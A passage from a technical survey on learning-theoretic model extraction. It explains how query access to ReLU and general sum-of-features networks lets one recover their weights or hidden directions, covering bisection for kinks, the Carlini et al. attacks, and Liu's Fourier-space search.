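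When there are more units than inputs, such a z generally doesn't exist. Carlini and colleagues then try all 2^n combinations of signs for the n units and use least squares to check which one fits the outputs. This takes few queries, but the computation grows exponentially with n, from about a million combinations for 20 units to more than 10^38 for 128.

Daniely and Granot avoid the search by accepting either sign. Because a wrong sign adds only a linear error, the learner can correct all these errors together at the end. Using the three jumps exactly as measured, the example gives

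ReLU(−6x1 − 8x2 + 10) + ReLU(4x1 − 3x2) − ReLU(2x2),

in which the first two units have the wrong sign. Subtracting this from f leaves 2x1 + 11x2 − 10 at every input, and three queries are enough to determine that function. Adding it back makes the copy functionally equivalent to the original. For a network with one hidden layer, a learner who wants only the function therefore never has to settle the signs.

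### From gradient queries to working attacks

The first guarantee for this approach concerned services that explain their predictions. A common explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that influenced the result. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can quickly reconstruct a model from a service that returns these gradients.

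Their theorem covers networks with n ReLU units, no biases, and linearly independent weight vectors, so n is at most the input dimension d. If the oracle returns both the output and the gradient, the algorithm recovers the function exactly with probability 1 − p using O(n log(n/p)) queries. This bound doesn't depend on d because each gradient already contains d numbers. The network has about dn parameters, so no method can improve on the bound by more than the logarithmic factor. If the oracle returns only outputs, the learner has to estimate each gradient from about d queries, and the bound becomes O(dn log(n/p)).

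The logarithm comes from the bisection. On a random line, the probability that two given kinks lie closer together than ε is at most proportional to ε^(2/3), and the probability that a given kink lies farther out than l is at most 2/(πl). With n units there are fewer than n² pairs, so the learner can set ε to a negative power of n and l to a positive power of n such that all the kinks probably lie within l and at least ε apart. Each bisection then takes about log(l/ε) steps, which is proportional to log n.

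The proof uses linear independence twice. The gradient at any input is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on, and with independent vectors, different sets of units have different sums. If the gradients at the two ends of an interval are equal, the interval contains no kink and the bisection can skip it. The proof also uses independence to recover the signs. Milli and colleagues query n inputs from one linear piece together with their negatives. Without biases, a unit that is on at x is off at −x, so every unit is on in exactly one of the two groups. The 2n outputs then give a system of linear equations with a single solution.

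Milli and colleagues also tried a cruder method, training a copy to match the gradients without looking for kinks. On the image collection CIFAR10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, they queried a convolutional network with random noise. The copy reached 50% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 11% after 10,000 queries that returned only outputs. This is evidence that gradients help a thief even with networks the theorem doesn't cover, though the experiment didn't test whether the hidden directions could be recovered.

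Most services don't return gradients, so Jagielski and colleagues adapted the method to an oracle that returns only outputs. They estimated gradients by finite differences and dealt with rounding errors in computer arithmetic. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov made the attack far more precise and extended it to deeper networks.

Their version measures each weight at the kink itself. If x* is a kink of a unit with weight vector w and output weight a, and e_i is the i-th coordinate direction, then

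f(x* + h e_i) + f(x* − h e_i) − 2f(x*) = a h |w_i|,

because the linear contributions of all the other units cancel. For the unit 2 ReLU(3x1 + 4x2 − 5) this gives 6h and 8h, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The absolute value hides whether the two weights have the same sign, so the attack also steps along both coordinates together. Here that gives 14h, the sum of 6h and 8h, so the signs agree. With weights 3 and −4 it would give 2h.

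These measurements determine the first layer's weights to about 20 bits of precision. Carlini and colleagues then use this rough copy to predict many points on a unit's plane of kinks, search near each predicted point for the true kink, and solve for the weights again from the corrected points. This reduces the relative error of the weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or less. The step is essential in deeper networks, because an error of 10^−6 in the first layer grows to 10^−4 in the second and can prevent recovery of the third.

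The largest network they attacked had one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 parameters, and was trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The attack took about three million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. The table compares it with the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The worst-case errors are upper bounds, because computing the exact largest difference between two ReLU networks is NP-hard.

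| Inputs, hidden units, output | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 |
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 |
| 80, 40 and 20, 1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 |

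For networks with one hidden layer, the newer attack was more precise but used two to two and a half times as many queries. Measuring two gradients for each of the 128 units would take about 201,000 queries, a fifteenth of what the attack used. Much of the difference probably comes from the refinement, which requires about as many new kinks per unit as the unit has weights.

The savings in queries were on deeper networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 10 units each, an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding needed 2^22 queries, while the attack by Carlini and colleagues needed 2^16. With two layers of 20 units, the earlier attack failed in ten attempts, and Carlini and colleagues succeeded with 2^17.1 queries.

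The 4,020-parameter network in the table also has two hidden layers, so a kink on the search line may belong to either of them. Near a given input, the second layer acts as a fixed linear map, so a first-layer kink still reveals its unit's direction. To tell the layers apart, the attack computes a direction from each of many kinks. Kinks of the same first-layer unit give the same direction, while directions from second-layer kinks rarely repeat. After the attack recovers the first layer, it moves on to the second.

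All of this depends on an oracle that accepts any input, including ones that look nothing like a digit, and returns the raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker also has to know the architecture. Carlini and colleagues concede that adding noise or returning only the predicted label would easily break their attack, but later attacks have weaker requirements.

### When kinks nearly coincide

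Bisection works if the kinks are well separated and the slope differs from piece to piece. The trained networks in these experiments met these conditions well enough, but not every network does. The narrow bump described earlier has slope zero on both sides, so a learner who compares slopes at the ends and midpoint of an interval will usually find three zeros and miss the bump. Overcomplete networks can have many repeated slopes, because different sets of linearly dependent vectors can have the same sum.

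The 2021 theorem of Chen and colleagues covers these cases. Let F be any network with n ReLU units whose weight vectors have length at most R and whose biases are at most B. We can assume the output weights are 1 or −1 because a unit's scale is arbitrary. Their algorithm produces a network F′ whose mean squared error, E[(F(x) − F′(x))²], is at most ε when x is a standard Gaussian input. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, n, R, B and 1/ε. The theorem doesn't require independent or well-separated directions, and n may be larger than d.

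The algorithm uses a grid instead of bisection. It draws a random line, divides a long segment of it into short, equal intervals, and measures the gradient at the midpoint of each. For every pair of intervals, neighbouring or not, it takes the difference between the two gradients as the weight vector of a candidate unit and computes a bias in a similar way. Finally, it queries the network at random Gaussian inputs and uses linear regression to fit the outputs with a combination of the candidates plus a linear function.

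When a kink is isolated, there is a clean interval on each side, and one of the candidates is exactly the right unit up to sign. The difficulty is what to do with kinks that crowd together. Chen and colleagues prove that on a random line this happens, with high probability, only to units that are nearly alike. Their directions are almost parallel or almost opposite, and their planes of kinks almost coincide. A whole cluster of such units then behaves like something much simpler, and the total jump in the gradient across the cluster shows what that is:

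- If the total jump is large enough, two ReLU units facing in opposite directions along the jump can replace the cluster with little error.
- If the total jump is close to zero, the gradient is nearly the same on both sides, and a linear function can replace the cluster.

The learner has already measured the jump, because the intervals just before and after the cluster are one of the grid's pairs. The right candidate is therefore available to the regression, even though the learner never determines how many units the cluster contains.

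The units ReLU(x − a) and ReLU(x − a − δ) have kinks a distance δ apart, and their jumps in slope add up to 2. Replacing them with the single unit ReLU(2x − 2a − δ), whose kink lies halfway between theirs, leaves an error in the shape of a bump δ wide and δ/2 high. If the network also contains −ReLU(2x − 2a − δ), the three jumps are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero, and replacing all three units with the zero function leaves the same error. For a standard Gaussian input, the mean square of this error is at most about δ³/30, so a learner that tolerates a mean squared error of ε = 10^−6 can ignore any bump narrower than about 0.03.

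The learner still has to find the wider bumps, which takes on the order of 1/δ queries, so the number of queries grows as a power of 1/ε rather than as log(1/ε). The bounds R and B are necessary for a similar reason. With large enough weights, even an extremely narrow bump can have a large mean square, and the learner would need an enormous number of queries to find it.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the copy approximates the original function, but not that it recovers the original directions. Three units that together form a narrow bump may be missed completely, and units in a cluster may appear as one. The regression may also give weight to candidates that don't correspond to any original unit, and the copy can be much wider than the original network. Moreover, the error is averaged over Gaussian inputs, so it can be large on rare inputs. For example, the unit ReLU(x1 − 6) is active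 so rarely that leaving it out causes a mean squared error of only about 5 × 10^−11, but the copy is then wrong by 4 at x1 = 10.

The exponents are also too large for practical use. In the algorithm as written, halving the root-mean-square error makes the intervals about 23 times shorter, so the number of pairs grows more than 500-fold. But the theorem holds for every choice of weights, so a company can't make a ReLU network with one hidden layer hard to imitate on Gaussian inputs by choosing unusual weights, unless the weights are extremely large or the oracle's answers are inexact. Chen and colleagues suggest that the right kind of noise in the answers might make the problem provably hard.

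### Exact recovery and a second hidden layer

Daniely and Granot aim for an exact copy and exclude networks that can't be copied exactly. They call a network regular if it meets several conditions that depend on a small number, here called ρ. Along each coordinate axis, for example, the kinks must be at least ρ apart, and no two linear pieces may have the same formula, which rules out the bump. For a regular network with one hidden layer of any width, they recover the function at every input with O(n log(1/ρ) + nd) queries. The first term comes from bisection along a single axis, and the second from finding one pair of gradients per unit. The learner doesn't need to know the width beforehand.

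Daniely and Granot argue that regularity is a mild condition. The networks that violate it for every ρ form a set of measure zero, and adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight almost always produces a network with log(1/ρ) polynomial in d. Even this tiny change makes a narrow bump easy to find, because the slopes on its two sides then differ by roughly 2^−d, and an oracle with exact answers reveals the difference. For a network with 784 inputs, 2^−784 is far below the precision of 64-bit arithmetic. In the worst cases, the bound on queries therefore requires more precision than any real service provides. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that inexact answers may spoil the reconstruction when ρ is very small.

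They also prove the first polynomial guarantee for what they call three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers and an output layer. Let the hidden layers have n1 and n2 units. In addition to regularity, the theorem has two conditions:

- The first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs (n1 ≤ d).
- The output responds to any small change in a single first-layer unit's value. More precisely, the partial derivatives of the upper layers are never zero on non-negative inputs. Daniely and Granot show that this holds for most networks when n2 is at least 3.5 times n1.

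Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers the function exactly, with time and queries polynomial in d, n1, n2 and log(1/ρ).

The algorithm first finds all the kinks along one axis and the plane each one lies on. It then decides which planes belong to the first layer. A first-layer unit has kinks along its entire plane. A second-layer unit receives its inputs through the first layer, so its surface of kinks bends wherever it crosses a first-layer plane. The algorithm therefore follows each plane past all the others and checks whether there is still a kink on the far side. If the kink has disappeared, the plane belongs to the second layer.

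The remaining steps use the two extra conditions. Because n1 is at most d, the learner can change one first-layer unit while holding the others fixed, which settles the signs as described above. The second condition ensures that this change affects the output. The learner can also solve for an input that produces any chosen non-negative values in the first layer. It can therefore query the upper layers as if they were a separate network with one hidden layer and apply the earlier algorithm to them.

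It is less certain how far this applies to trained networks. Daniely and Granot consider regularity likely, because training starts from random weights, but they don't prove that it survives training. They warn that pruning, which sets many weights to exactly zero, may destroy it. They also say that networks with two or three layers are too shallow for practical use. Carlini and colleagues extracted networks with up to three hidden layers in their experiments, but they didn't prove that the attack always works.

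### Why the method needs kinks

Every algorithm in this section searches for a place where one unit's slope changes abruptly and the others' don't, which a network with smooth activations doesn't have. For example, f(x1, x2) = tanh(x1) + tanh(0.6x1 + 0.8x2) has hidden directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its gradient is (1.6, 0.8) at the origin and about (0.847, 0.569) at (1, 0). The difference between these gradients, scaled to length 1, is about (0.956, 0.293) up to sign. This matches neither hidden direction because both units' slopes changed between the two points.

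In a ReLU network, moving the two points closer together removes the mixture, because a short enough interval around a typical kink contains no other. In a tanh network, both contributions shrink in proportion to the distance, so the mixture stays. Bisection fails too, since the gradients at two points nearly always differ and comparing them no longer shows which half to search. Approximating tanh by many short linear pieces doesn't help either, because the oracle returns values of the smooth function, which don't contain the approximation's kinks. Carlini and colleagues accordingly name piecewise linear activations as the one assumption essential to their attack.

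## Searching Fourier space when the activations are arbitrary

A learner who doesn't know whether the responses are smooth or kinked needs a method that works for any ridge function. Liu's algorithm does so by using the Fourier transform, which turns each hidden direction into a line that the learner can search for. It works even when there are more lines than input dimensions.

### From ridge functions to lines

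The Fourier transform breaks a function up into waves. For a function σ of one variable, the wave with frequency t is e^(itz) = cos(tz) + i sin(tz), and

σ(z) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ σ̂(t) e^(itz) dt.

The Fourier transform of σ is σ̂, and σ̂(t) gives the size and phase of the wave with frequency t. For example, sin(2z) equals (e^(2iz) − e^(−2iz))/(2i), so it contains only the frequencies 2 and −2. In d dimensions, a frequency is a vector y. The wave e^(iy·x) oscillates along the direction of y, faster if y is longer, and is constant in directions perpendicular to y.

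To get the waves in a ridge function, put z = v·x into the formula:

σ(v·x) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ σ̂(t) e^(i(tv)·x) dt.

Every frequency on the right is a multiple of v, so the transform of σ(v·x) lies entirely on the line through the origin in the direction v, whatever σ is. The choice of σ only affects how the transform is spread along that line. For sin(2z), the transform is concentrated at two points. For tanh, it covers the whole line but fades quickly, and its squared size is about 13,500 times smaller at frequency 4 than at frequency 1. For a ReLU, whose kink contains waves of every frequency, it is only 256 times smaller.

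The Fourier transform of a sum of n features lies on n lines through the origin. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) uses this fact to prove a limit on what networks with one hidden layer can compute, which holds even if every hidden unit has a different activation. Far from the origin in d dimensions, narrow tubes around n lines cover a fraction of roughly n·e^(−d) of all directions. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs exponential width to approximate a function with high-frequency waves in every direction, although a small network with two hidden layers can approximate one. The same sparseness helps a learner, whose search can discard almost all of frequency space because it is empty.

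The quantity the learner measures is Fourier mass, the squared size of the transform added up over a region of frequencies. For a sum of features this is not yet well defined, because a response such as a sine never dies away and its transform is infinitely concentrated on a line. Liu therefore multiplies f by a wide Gaussian:

fℓ(x) = f(x) e^(−‖x‖²/(2ℓ²)).

To see what this does to one ridge function, write x = sv + z with z perpendicular to v. The response depends only on s, and the Gaussian splits into a factor for s and a factor for z. The transform splits in the same way. The integral over s gives the transform of the response σℓ(s) = σ(s)e^(−s²/(2ℓ²)), and the integral over z gives the transform of a Gaussian, which is another Gaussian. The result at frequency y is

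σ̂ℓ(v·y) · ℓ^(d−1) · e^(−ℓ²r²/2),

where r is the distance from y to the line through v. The mass is the square of this, so it falls off like e^(−ℓ²r²). With ℓ = 10, it drops to 37% at a distance of 0.1 from the line and to about 10^−11 at a distance of 0.5. Each line has become a tube with a width of about 1/ℓ. A larger ℓ makes the tubes thinner, but the learner then has to query inputs farther from the origin.

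Take the three-dimensional function

f(x) = sin(2 v1·x) + sin(3 v2·x), with v1 = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and v2 = (0.48, −0.6, 0.64).

Its transform has four small round spots, at ±2v1 = ±(1.2, 0.96, 1.28) and ±3v2 = ±(1.44, −1.8, 1.92). We measure mass in units of (πℓ²)^(d/2), the total mass of a function that equals 1 or −1 at every input, so each spot has mass 1/4. A learner who finds the spots can scale their positions to length 1 to get the hidden directions, up to sign.

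### Estimating mass from pairs of queries

The oracle returns values of f and not of its transform, so the learner needs a way to compute one from the other. Choose perpendicular axes b1, ..., bd of length 1, write yj = y·bj for the coordinates of a frequency, and let

w(y) = exp(−K1(y1 − p1)² − ... − Kk(yk − pk)²).

This weight is 1 where the first k coordinates of y equal p1, ..., pk. It drops towards zero once any of these coordinates yj differs from pj by more than about 1/√Kj, and it does not depend on the remaining coordinates. It therefore picks out a thick slice of frequency space, and the learner needs the mass in that slice, ∫ |f̂ℓ(y)|² w(y) dy.

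Writing out the square of the transform gives a double integral over two inputs x and x′:

|f̂ℓ(y)|² = (2π)^(−d) ∬ fℓ(x) fℓ(x′) e^(−iy·(x − x′)) dx dx′.

The frequency y appears only in the last factor, so multiplying by w(y) and integrating over y turns that factor into a function of the difference Δ = x − x′. For a Gaussian weight, this function is e^(−ip·Δ) times the probability density of a Gaussian Δ with variance 2Kj along bj for each fixed coordinate j and no component along the other bj. Here p = p1b1 + ... + pkbk.

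The learner can also turn the integral over x into an average. If x now denotes the midpoint of the pair, the two Gaussian factors in fℓ(x − Δ/2) and fℓ(x + Δ/2) multiply to e^(−‖x‖²/ℓ²) e^(−‖Δ‖²/(4ℓ²)). The first of these is (πℓ²)^(d/2) times the density of a Gaussian with variance ℓ²/2 in each coordinate. The mass in the slice is therefore

(πℓ²)^(d/2) · E[ f(x − Δ/2) · f(x + Δ/2) · e^(−‖Δ‖²/(4ℓ²)) · e^(−ip·Δ) ],

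where E is the average over random x and Δ. To estimate it, the learner draws many pairs (x, Δ), queries the two inputs x − Δ/2 and x + Δ/2 for each, multiplies the two answers by the known factors, and takes the mean.

A single wave f(x) = sin(ω·x) shows why this works. The product of the two answers is

sin(ω·(x − Δ/2)) · sin(ω·(x + Δ/2)) = ½ cos(ω·Δ) − ½ cos(2ω·x).

The second term averages to nearly zero because x ranges over many periods of the wave. The first term is a wave in Δ with the hidden frequency ω. Multiplying it by the phase e^(−ip·Δ) tests whether p matches ω in the fixed coordinates. The product averages to about 1/4 if they match; otherwise, positive and negative values cancel. With several features, the learner also gets products of one feature's wave at the first input with another's at the second. These also average to nearly zero if the two frequencies differ by much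 more than 1/ℓ.

When f stays between −1 and 1, every term in the average has size at most 1, so m pairs give an error of about 1/√m in any dimension. If each answer may be off by ε, Liu's bound on the total error is

8(ε + √(2 log(8/δ)/m))

in the same units, with probability at least 1 − δ. The error ε enters only through a constant factor. In a second difference, by contrast, the learner has to divide it by the square of a small step.

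The position p appears only in the phase and doesn't affect the two inputs in a pair, so the learner can use the same answers to estimate the mass of every slice with the same widths. Liu's proof counts the queries for each slice separately, and the total is still polynomial, but a learner who pays for each query would save money by reusing the answers.

The slice needs soft edges. An exact plane of frequencies has no volume and so no mass. A slab with sharp edges, which counts all frequencies within h of p1 and no others, has a well-defined mass but is hard to sample. It would replace the Gaussian density of Δ1 with sin(hΔ1)/(πΔ1), which takes negative values, so the learner can't draw Δ1 from it. The learner could draw from its absolute value and attach the signs afterwards, but the absolute values add up to more than 1, even after the damping factor. This excess multiplies with each coordinate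 fixed, so the noise in the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. A Gaussian weight avoids this because its transform is positive everywhere. Some other weights, such as a triangular one, also have non-negative transforms, but the Gaussian is easy to combine with the window that defines fℓ.

### Goldreich and Levin's search over Boolean functions

The learner can now measure the mass of any slice, but there are far too many small regions of frequency space to check one by one. Liu avoids this with a method based on an algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 for cryptography. Their algorithm deals with functions of N variables, where each variable is 1 or −1.

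The waves of such a function are products of variables, one for each of the 2^N subsets. For example, the majority vote of three variables is

½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

Each of the four coefficients squared is 1/4. For any function with values 1 and −1, the squares add up to 1, so they behave like the Fourier mass of a sum of features. The aim is to find the large coefficients without computing all 2^N.

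The algorithm starts with all subsets in one group. It splits the group into subsets that contain x1 and subsets that don't, and estimates the total squared coefficient, or weight, of each half. It drops any half whose weight is below a threshold, splits the rest by x2, and so on. For the majority vote, the first split gives two halves of weight 1/2, and the second gives four groups of weight 1/4. The third gives eight single subsets, four with weight 1/4 and four with weight zero. *The Fourier Transform of Restrictions of Functions on the Slice* (2021) credits this divide-and-conquer strategy to Kushilevitz and Mansour.

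The weights add up to 1, so if the algorithm keeps only groups with weight at least θ², it never holds more than 1/θ² of them. According to *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021), the final list has on the order of 1/θ² entries. With high probability, it includes every coefficient of size at least θ and none smaller than θ/2. A standard implementation described in *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) uses a constant times (N/θ⁶) log(N/(δθ)) queries, where δ is the probability of failure. It reuses its random choices for all the groups in a round, much as Liu's learner could reuse pairs.

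The algorithm estimates the weight of a group from pairs of queries too. O'Donnell (2021) proves the identity behind this in a textbook on Boolean functions. Once the algorithm has decided about some of the variables, each setting of the undecided variables leaves a function of the decided ones, and the chosen product has a coefficient in that function. The weight of the group is the average of this coefficient's square over all settings. Expanding the square gives an average over pairs of inputs that agree on the undecided variables and differ only on the decided ones. In Liu's estimator, the two inputs likewise differ only along the axes b1, ..., bk whose coordinates the search has fixed.

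*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) had already applied the Boolean search to a neural network's internal activations, describing it as a branch-and-bound method. Liu's setting is harder because frequencies are continuous. A subset either contains x1 or doesn't, but a frequency can fall between two grid points and give both a substantial mass. The slices also overlap, so their masses don't add up to the total, and the counting argument that keeps the Boolean search small no longer applies. Liu replaces it with an argument about the geometry of lines.

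### Fixing one coordinate at a time

The algorithm begins by choosing the axes b1, ..., bd at random. It then lays a fine grid over the possible values of the first two coordinates and leaves out a small disc around the origin. Every remaining grid point is the start of a separate search, which adds one coordinate at a time:

1. With the first k coordinates fixed, try every value on a fine grid for coordinate k + 1 and estimate the mass of the corresponding slice.
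2. Discard all values whose slice has a mass below the threshold.
3. If several neighbouring values survive, keep one of them.
4. Repeat with the next coordinate. If no value survives, give up on this starting point.

When all d coordinates are fixed, the algorithm divides the resulting vector by its length and returns it as a direction. Many starting points lead to the same line because a response such as tanh has mass at many frequencies along it. The algorithm therefore finishes by keeping only well-separated directions, where the sine of the angle between any two is at least γ/2.

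The search must exclude the disc around the origin because all the lines meet there. Mass near the origin may come from any feature or from several at once, so it doesn't help identify a single direction.

For the example function, we take ℓ = 100 and use the ordinary coordinate axes as b1, b2 and b3 to keep the numbers readable. Every probing slice has K = 100 in each fixed coordinate, which makes it about 0.1 wide, and all the grids have steps of 0.1. A spot at ω then contributes about ¼·exp(−100·D²) to a slice at p, where D is the distance between ω and p in the fixed coordinates. We set the threshold at 0.1.

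The spot at (1.2, 0.96, 1.28) is close to the starting point (1.2, 1.0) in its first two coordinates. The table shows the mass at different values of the third coordinate for this starting point and two of its neighbours.

| Starting point | Third coordinate 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.0) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| (1.2, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| (1.1, 1.0) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

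From (1.2, 1.0), the values 1.2 and 1.3 for the third coordinate both pass the threshold, because the true value, 1.28, lies between them. The algorithm keeps one of them. If it keeps 1.3, it divides (1.2, 1.0, 1.3) by its length and returns about (0.590, 0.492, 0.640), which is within one degree of v1 = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The start at (1.2, 0.9) leads to almost the same direction, so the algorithm discards one of the two. No value passes the threshold from (1.1, 1.0), so the search from that start ends.

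The search finds v2 in the same way. The spot at (1.44, −1.8, 1.92) lies near the starting point (1.4, −1.8), where the third-coordinate values 1.9 and 2.0 have masses of 0.20 and 0.11. Keeping 1.9 gives the direction (0.472, −0.606, 0.640), again within one degree of v2. The two spots at −2v1 and −3v2 give the same directions with opposite sign. Nearly all other starting points are empty. At (1.0, 0), for example, the nearest spot is almost 1 away in the first two coordinates, and its contribution is below 10^−40.

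If each grid runs from −2.5 to 2.5, there are about 130,000 slices to estimate. They all have the same widths, so one batch of queries is enough for all of them. With 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 queries, an estimate is typically off by about 0.002.

In three dimensions this search is no better than checking every point on a grid, but it is more efficient from the fourth coordinate on. A fourth coordinate makes the exhaustive grid 51 times larger, about 6.8 million points. The search has only eight candidates left at that stage, two for each spot, and tries 51 values for each, so it adds 408 slices. Each further coordinate again multiplies the grid by 51 but adds only 408 slices to the search. With 100 grid values per coordinate and d = 100, an exhaustive search would need 10^200 points, while Liu's search needs fewer than 10^8 slices.

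The proof uses much less favourable parameters, with a grid for each coordinate that runs from −ℓ² to ℓ² in steps of roughly √d/ℓ. With these parameters, fixing the third coordinate alone takes on the order of 2,000·ℓ⁹/d^1.5 slices, or about 2 × 10^18 for ℓ = 100 and d = 100. The number of slices is polynomial, but too large for anyone to run the algorithm as written.

### Why each starting point leads to at most one line

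Liu proves that a slice has negligible mass unless some point tvᵢ on one of the lines is close to it in all the fixed coordinates. When the first two coordinates are fixed at a point away from the origin, it remains to determine how many lines can come close to that point.

Projected onto the plane of b1 and b2, each hidden line becomes a line through the origin. If these projected lines point in clearly different directions, at most one of them passes near any given point outside the disc. In the example, the projections of v1 and v2 are (0.6, 0.48) and (0.48, −0.6), which happen to be perpendicular. The starting point (1.2, 1.0) is almost on the first projected line and 1.56 away from the second, more than 15 times the width of the slice.

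Once only one line is left, it determines the remaining coordinates. The first two coordinates of tv1 are closest to (1.2, 1.0) at t ≈ 2.03, where its third coordinate is 0.64 × 2.03 ≈ 1.30. In higher dimensions, the same t would also give the fourth coordinate, the fifth and so on, so the number of candidates doesn't multiply from step to step.

The argument fails if the axes are badly chosen, because two lines that are far apart in d dimensions can have the same projection onto a particular plane. For example, if the second direction were (0.6, 0.48, −0.64), both lines would have the same projection onto the first two axes. A starting point near (1.2, 0.96) would then be compatible with both 1.28 and −1.28 as the third coordinate.

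Random axes make this unlikely. The projections of vi and vj are parallel only if the area of the parallelogram they span,

(vi·b1)(vj·b2) − (vj·b1)(vi·b2),

is zero. Once b1 is fixed, this expression is the product of b2 with the fixed vector (vi·b1)vj − (vj·b1)vi. Because the sine of the angle between the two directions is at least γ, the length of this vector is at least γ times the larger of |vi·b1| and |vj·b1|. A random b2 is rarely almost perpendicular to a given vector. The chance that their product is less than θ/√d times the vector's length is at most about 10θ. There are fewer than n² pairs of directions, so the learner can set θ to 1/(10n)³ and have all the projected lines separated at once, with probability at least 1 − 1/(10n). The same calculation ensures that no hidden direction is almost perpendicular to b1 or b2. Otherwise its line would barely leave the excluded disc.

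The separation this guarantees is small, so the probing slices must be much narrower than the smallest likely projection. If the projection of vi onto the first two axes has a length of only 0.01, a slice of width 0.1 leaves t uncertain by about 10 in either direction, and the later coordinates are just as uncertain. Liu makes the slices about √d/ℓ wide, where ℓ is a large enough polynomial in d, n, 1/γ and the other parameters.

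### Narrow slices for probing, wide slices afterwards

Even when only one line is left, two neighbouring values in the table pass the threshold. If the algorithm kept both at every step, the number of candidates could double each time, reaching as many as 2^(d−2) for d coordinates. It therefore keeps only one, which may not be the closest, so the spot may lie on the slope of the Gaussian slice instead of at its centre.

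With narrow slices, the resulting losses accumulate. If the algorithm keeps 1.2 for the third coordinate when the true value is 1.28, and the slice still has K = 100 in that coordinate, every later estimate is multiplied by e^(−0.64), or about 0.53. In high dimensions, much smaller losses can make the algorithm abandon a real direction. Losing 10% at each of 100 steps leaves less than 0.003% of the mass, which is far below any usable threshold.

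Liu therefore widens the slice in each coordinate as soon as the algorithm has chosen its value. In the example, lowering K from 100 to 25 doubles the width and raises the factor from 0.53 to 0.85. The general algorithm uses K = C2 = ℓ²/d for a probing slice and K = C1 = C2^0.9 for a coordinate it has already chosen, which makes the later slices much wider than the probing ones when ℓ is large. All the surviving values then fall within an interval that is short compared with the wider slice, so any one of them is good enough. Each coordinate keeps at least a fraction of about e^(−1/(5d)) of the mass, so at least about e^(−1/5), or 82%, remains after all d coordinates.

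The slices stay narrow in the first two coordinates throughout. The algorithm tries every grid point in those coordinates anyway, so one of its starting points is always close to the right spot. The narrow slices also exclude other lines.

### Why non-linear responses leave mass away from the origin

The search can find a direction only if its line has a noticeable amount of mass outside the excluded disc, and polynomial responses don't meet this condition. For a cubic response, the transform of z³e^(−z²/(2ℓ²)) is a polynomial in ℓt times e^(−ℓ²t²/2), so practically all of its mass lies within a few multiples of 1/ℓ of the origin. Increasing ℓ doesn't move the mass out of the area where the tubes overlap, because this region shrinks at the same rate as the width of the tubes.

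The Lipschitz constant L rules out all of these except linear responses, whose directions no algorithm can identify. Liu must then show that every other Lipschitz response has enough mass farther out, and first proves this for responses that stay between −1 and 1. Suppose that such a response σ changes by at least c between two points of the interval from −R to R. The windowed response σℓ, slightly smoothed, is close to σ on this interval when ℓ is large, so it still changes by at least c/2 between those points. Since the points are at most 2R apart, the integral of its squared slope is at least (c/2)²/(2R) = c²/(8R).

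In Fourier terms, taking the slope multiplies the wave with frequency t by it. The integral of the squared slope is therefore the Fourier mass with each frequency weighted by t², so low frequencies count for very little. The total mass of σℓ is at most ℓ√π, and the frequencies below some value a contribute at most a²ℓ√π to the weighted sum. With

a = c/(8√(Rℓ)),

this is about 22% of c²/(8R). Liu shows that the frequencies above roughly ℓ log ℓ also contribute little, because of the smoothing. Most of the slope must come from the frequencies in between, and Liu concludes that they have a mass of at least c²/(8Rℓ²).

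The lower limit a shrinks like 1/√ℓ and the width of the tubes shrinks like 1/ℓ, so a large enough ℓ separates the mass of this response from the region where the tubes overlap. With R = 1 and c = 0.5, a is about 6 times the width of a tube when ℓ = 10⁴ and about 60 times when ℓ = 10⁶.

ReLU and many other responses aren't bounded, so Liu applies the argument to their slopes. The learner smooths f by averaging it over small random displacements, then estimates its slope along a fixed direction u from differences between nearby inputs. This slope is again a sum of features with the same hidden directions. The response along vi is now u·vi times the smoothed derivative of σi, which is never larger than L. A linear response has a constant derivative, which disappears when the learner subtracts the slope at the origin. Any other response has a derivative that varies, so the argument for bounded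 responses applies to it. The learner repeats this with each coordinate axis as u, since u·vi may be zero for some of them. The estimated slopes are less accurate than the answers they come from. If the answers are off by ε, a step of √ε gives the slope to within about ε^0.4, for small enough ε.

The other features could still interfere with the mass on a given line. Points on the line through vi that are at least a from the origin are at least aγ from every other line, and the contribution of the other tubes decreases exponentially with the square of this distance. In Liu's bound, the exponent is about ℓγ²c²/(16Rd), so the window has to be wider when the directions are closer together, the responses are flatter, or there are more dimensions. For 100 features in 100 dimensions with γ = c = 0.1 and R = 1, the bound guarantees a positive mass only once ℓ exceeds about two billion, and the learner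 would have to query inputs with coordinates typically of that size. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the two sine waves in the example needed only ℓ = 100.

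## What the general theorem recovers and what it requires of the oracle

The Fourier search returns a list of directions. Liu adds a way to read the response along each direction, which gives one guarantee about the whole function (Theorem 2.7) and another about the directions alone (Corollary 2.8). Both guarantees cover nearly arbitrary responses but place strict conditions on the oracle.

### The two guarantees

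The target is a sum of features, and the oracle's answer may be off by up to ε at every input. The theorem has seven other parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Number of input dimensions |
| n | Number of features, which may be larger than d |
| L | Lipschitz constant of the responses |
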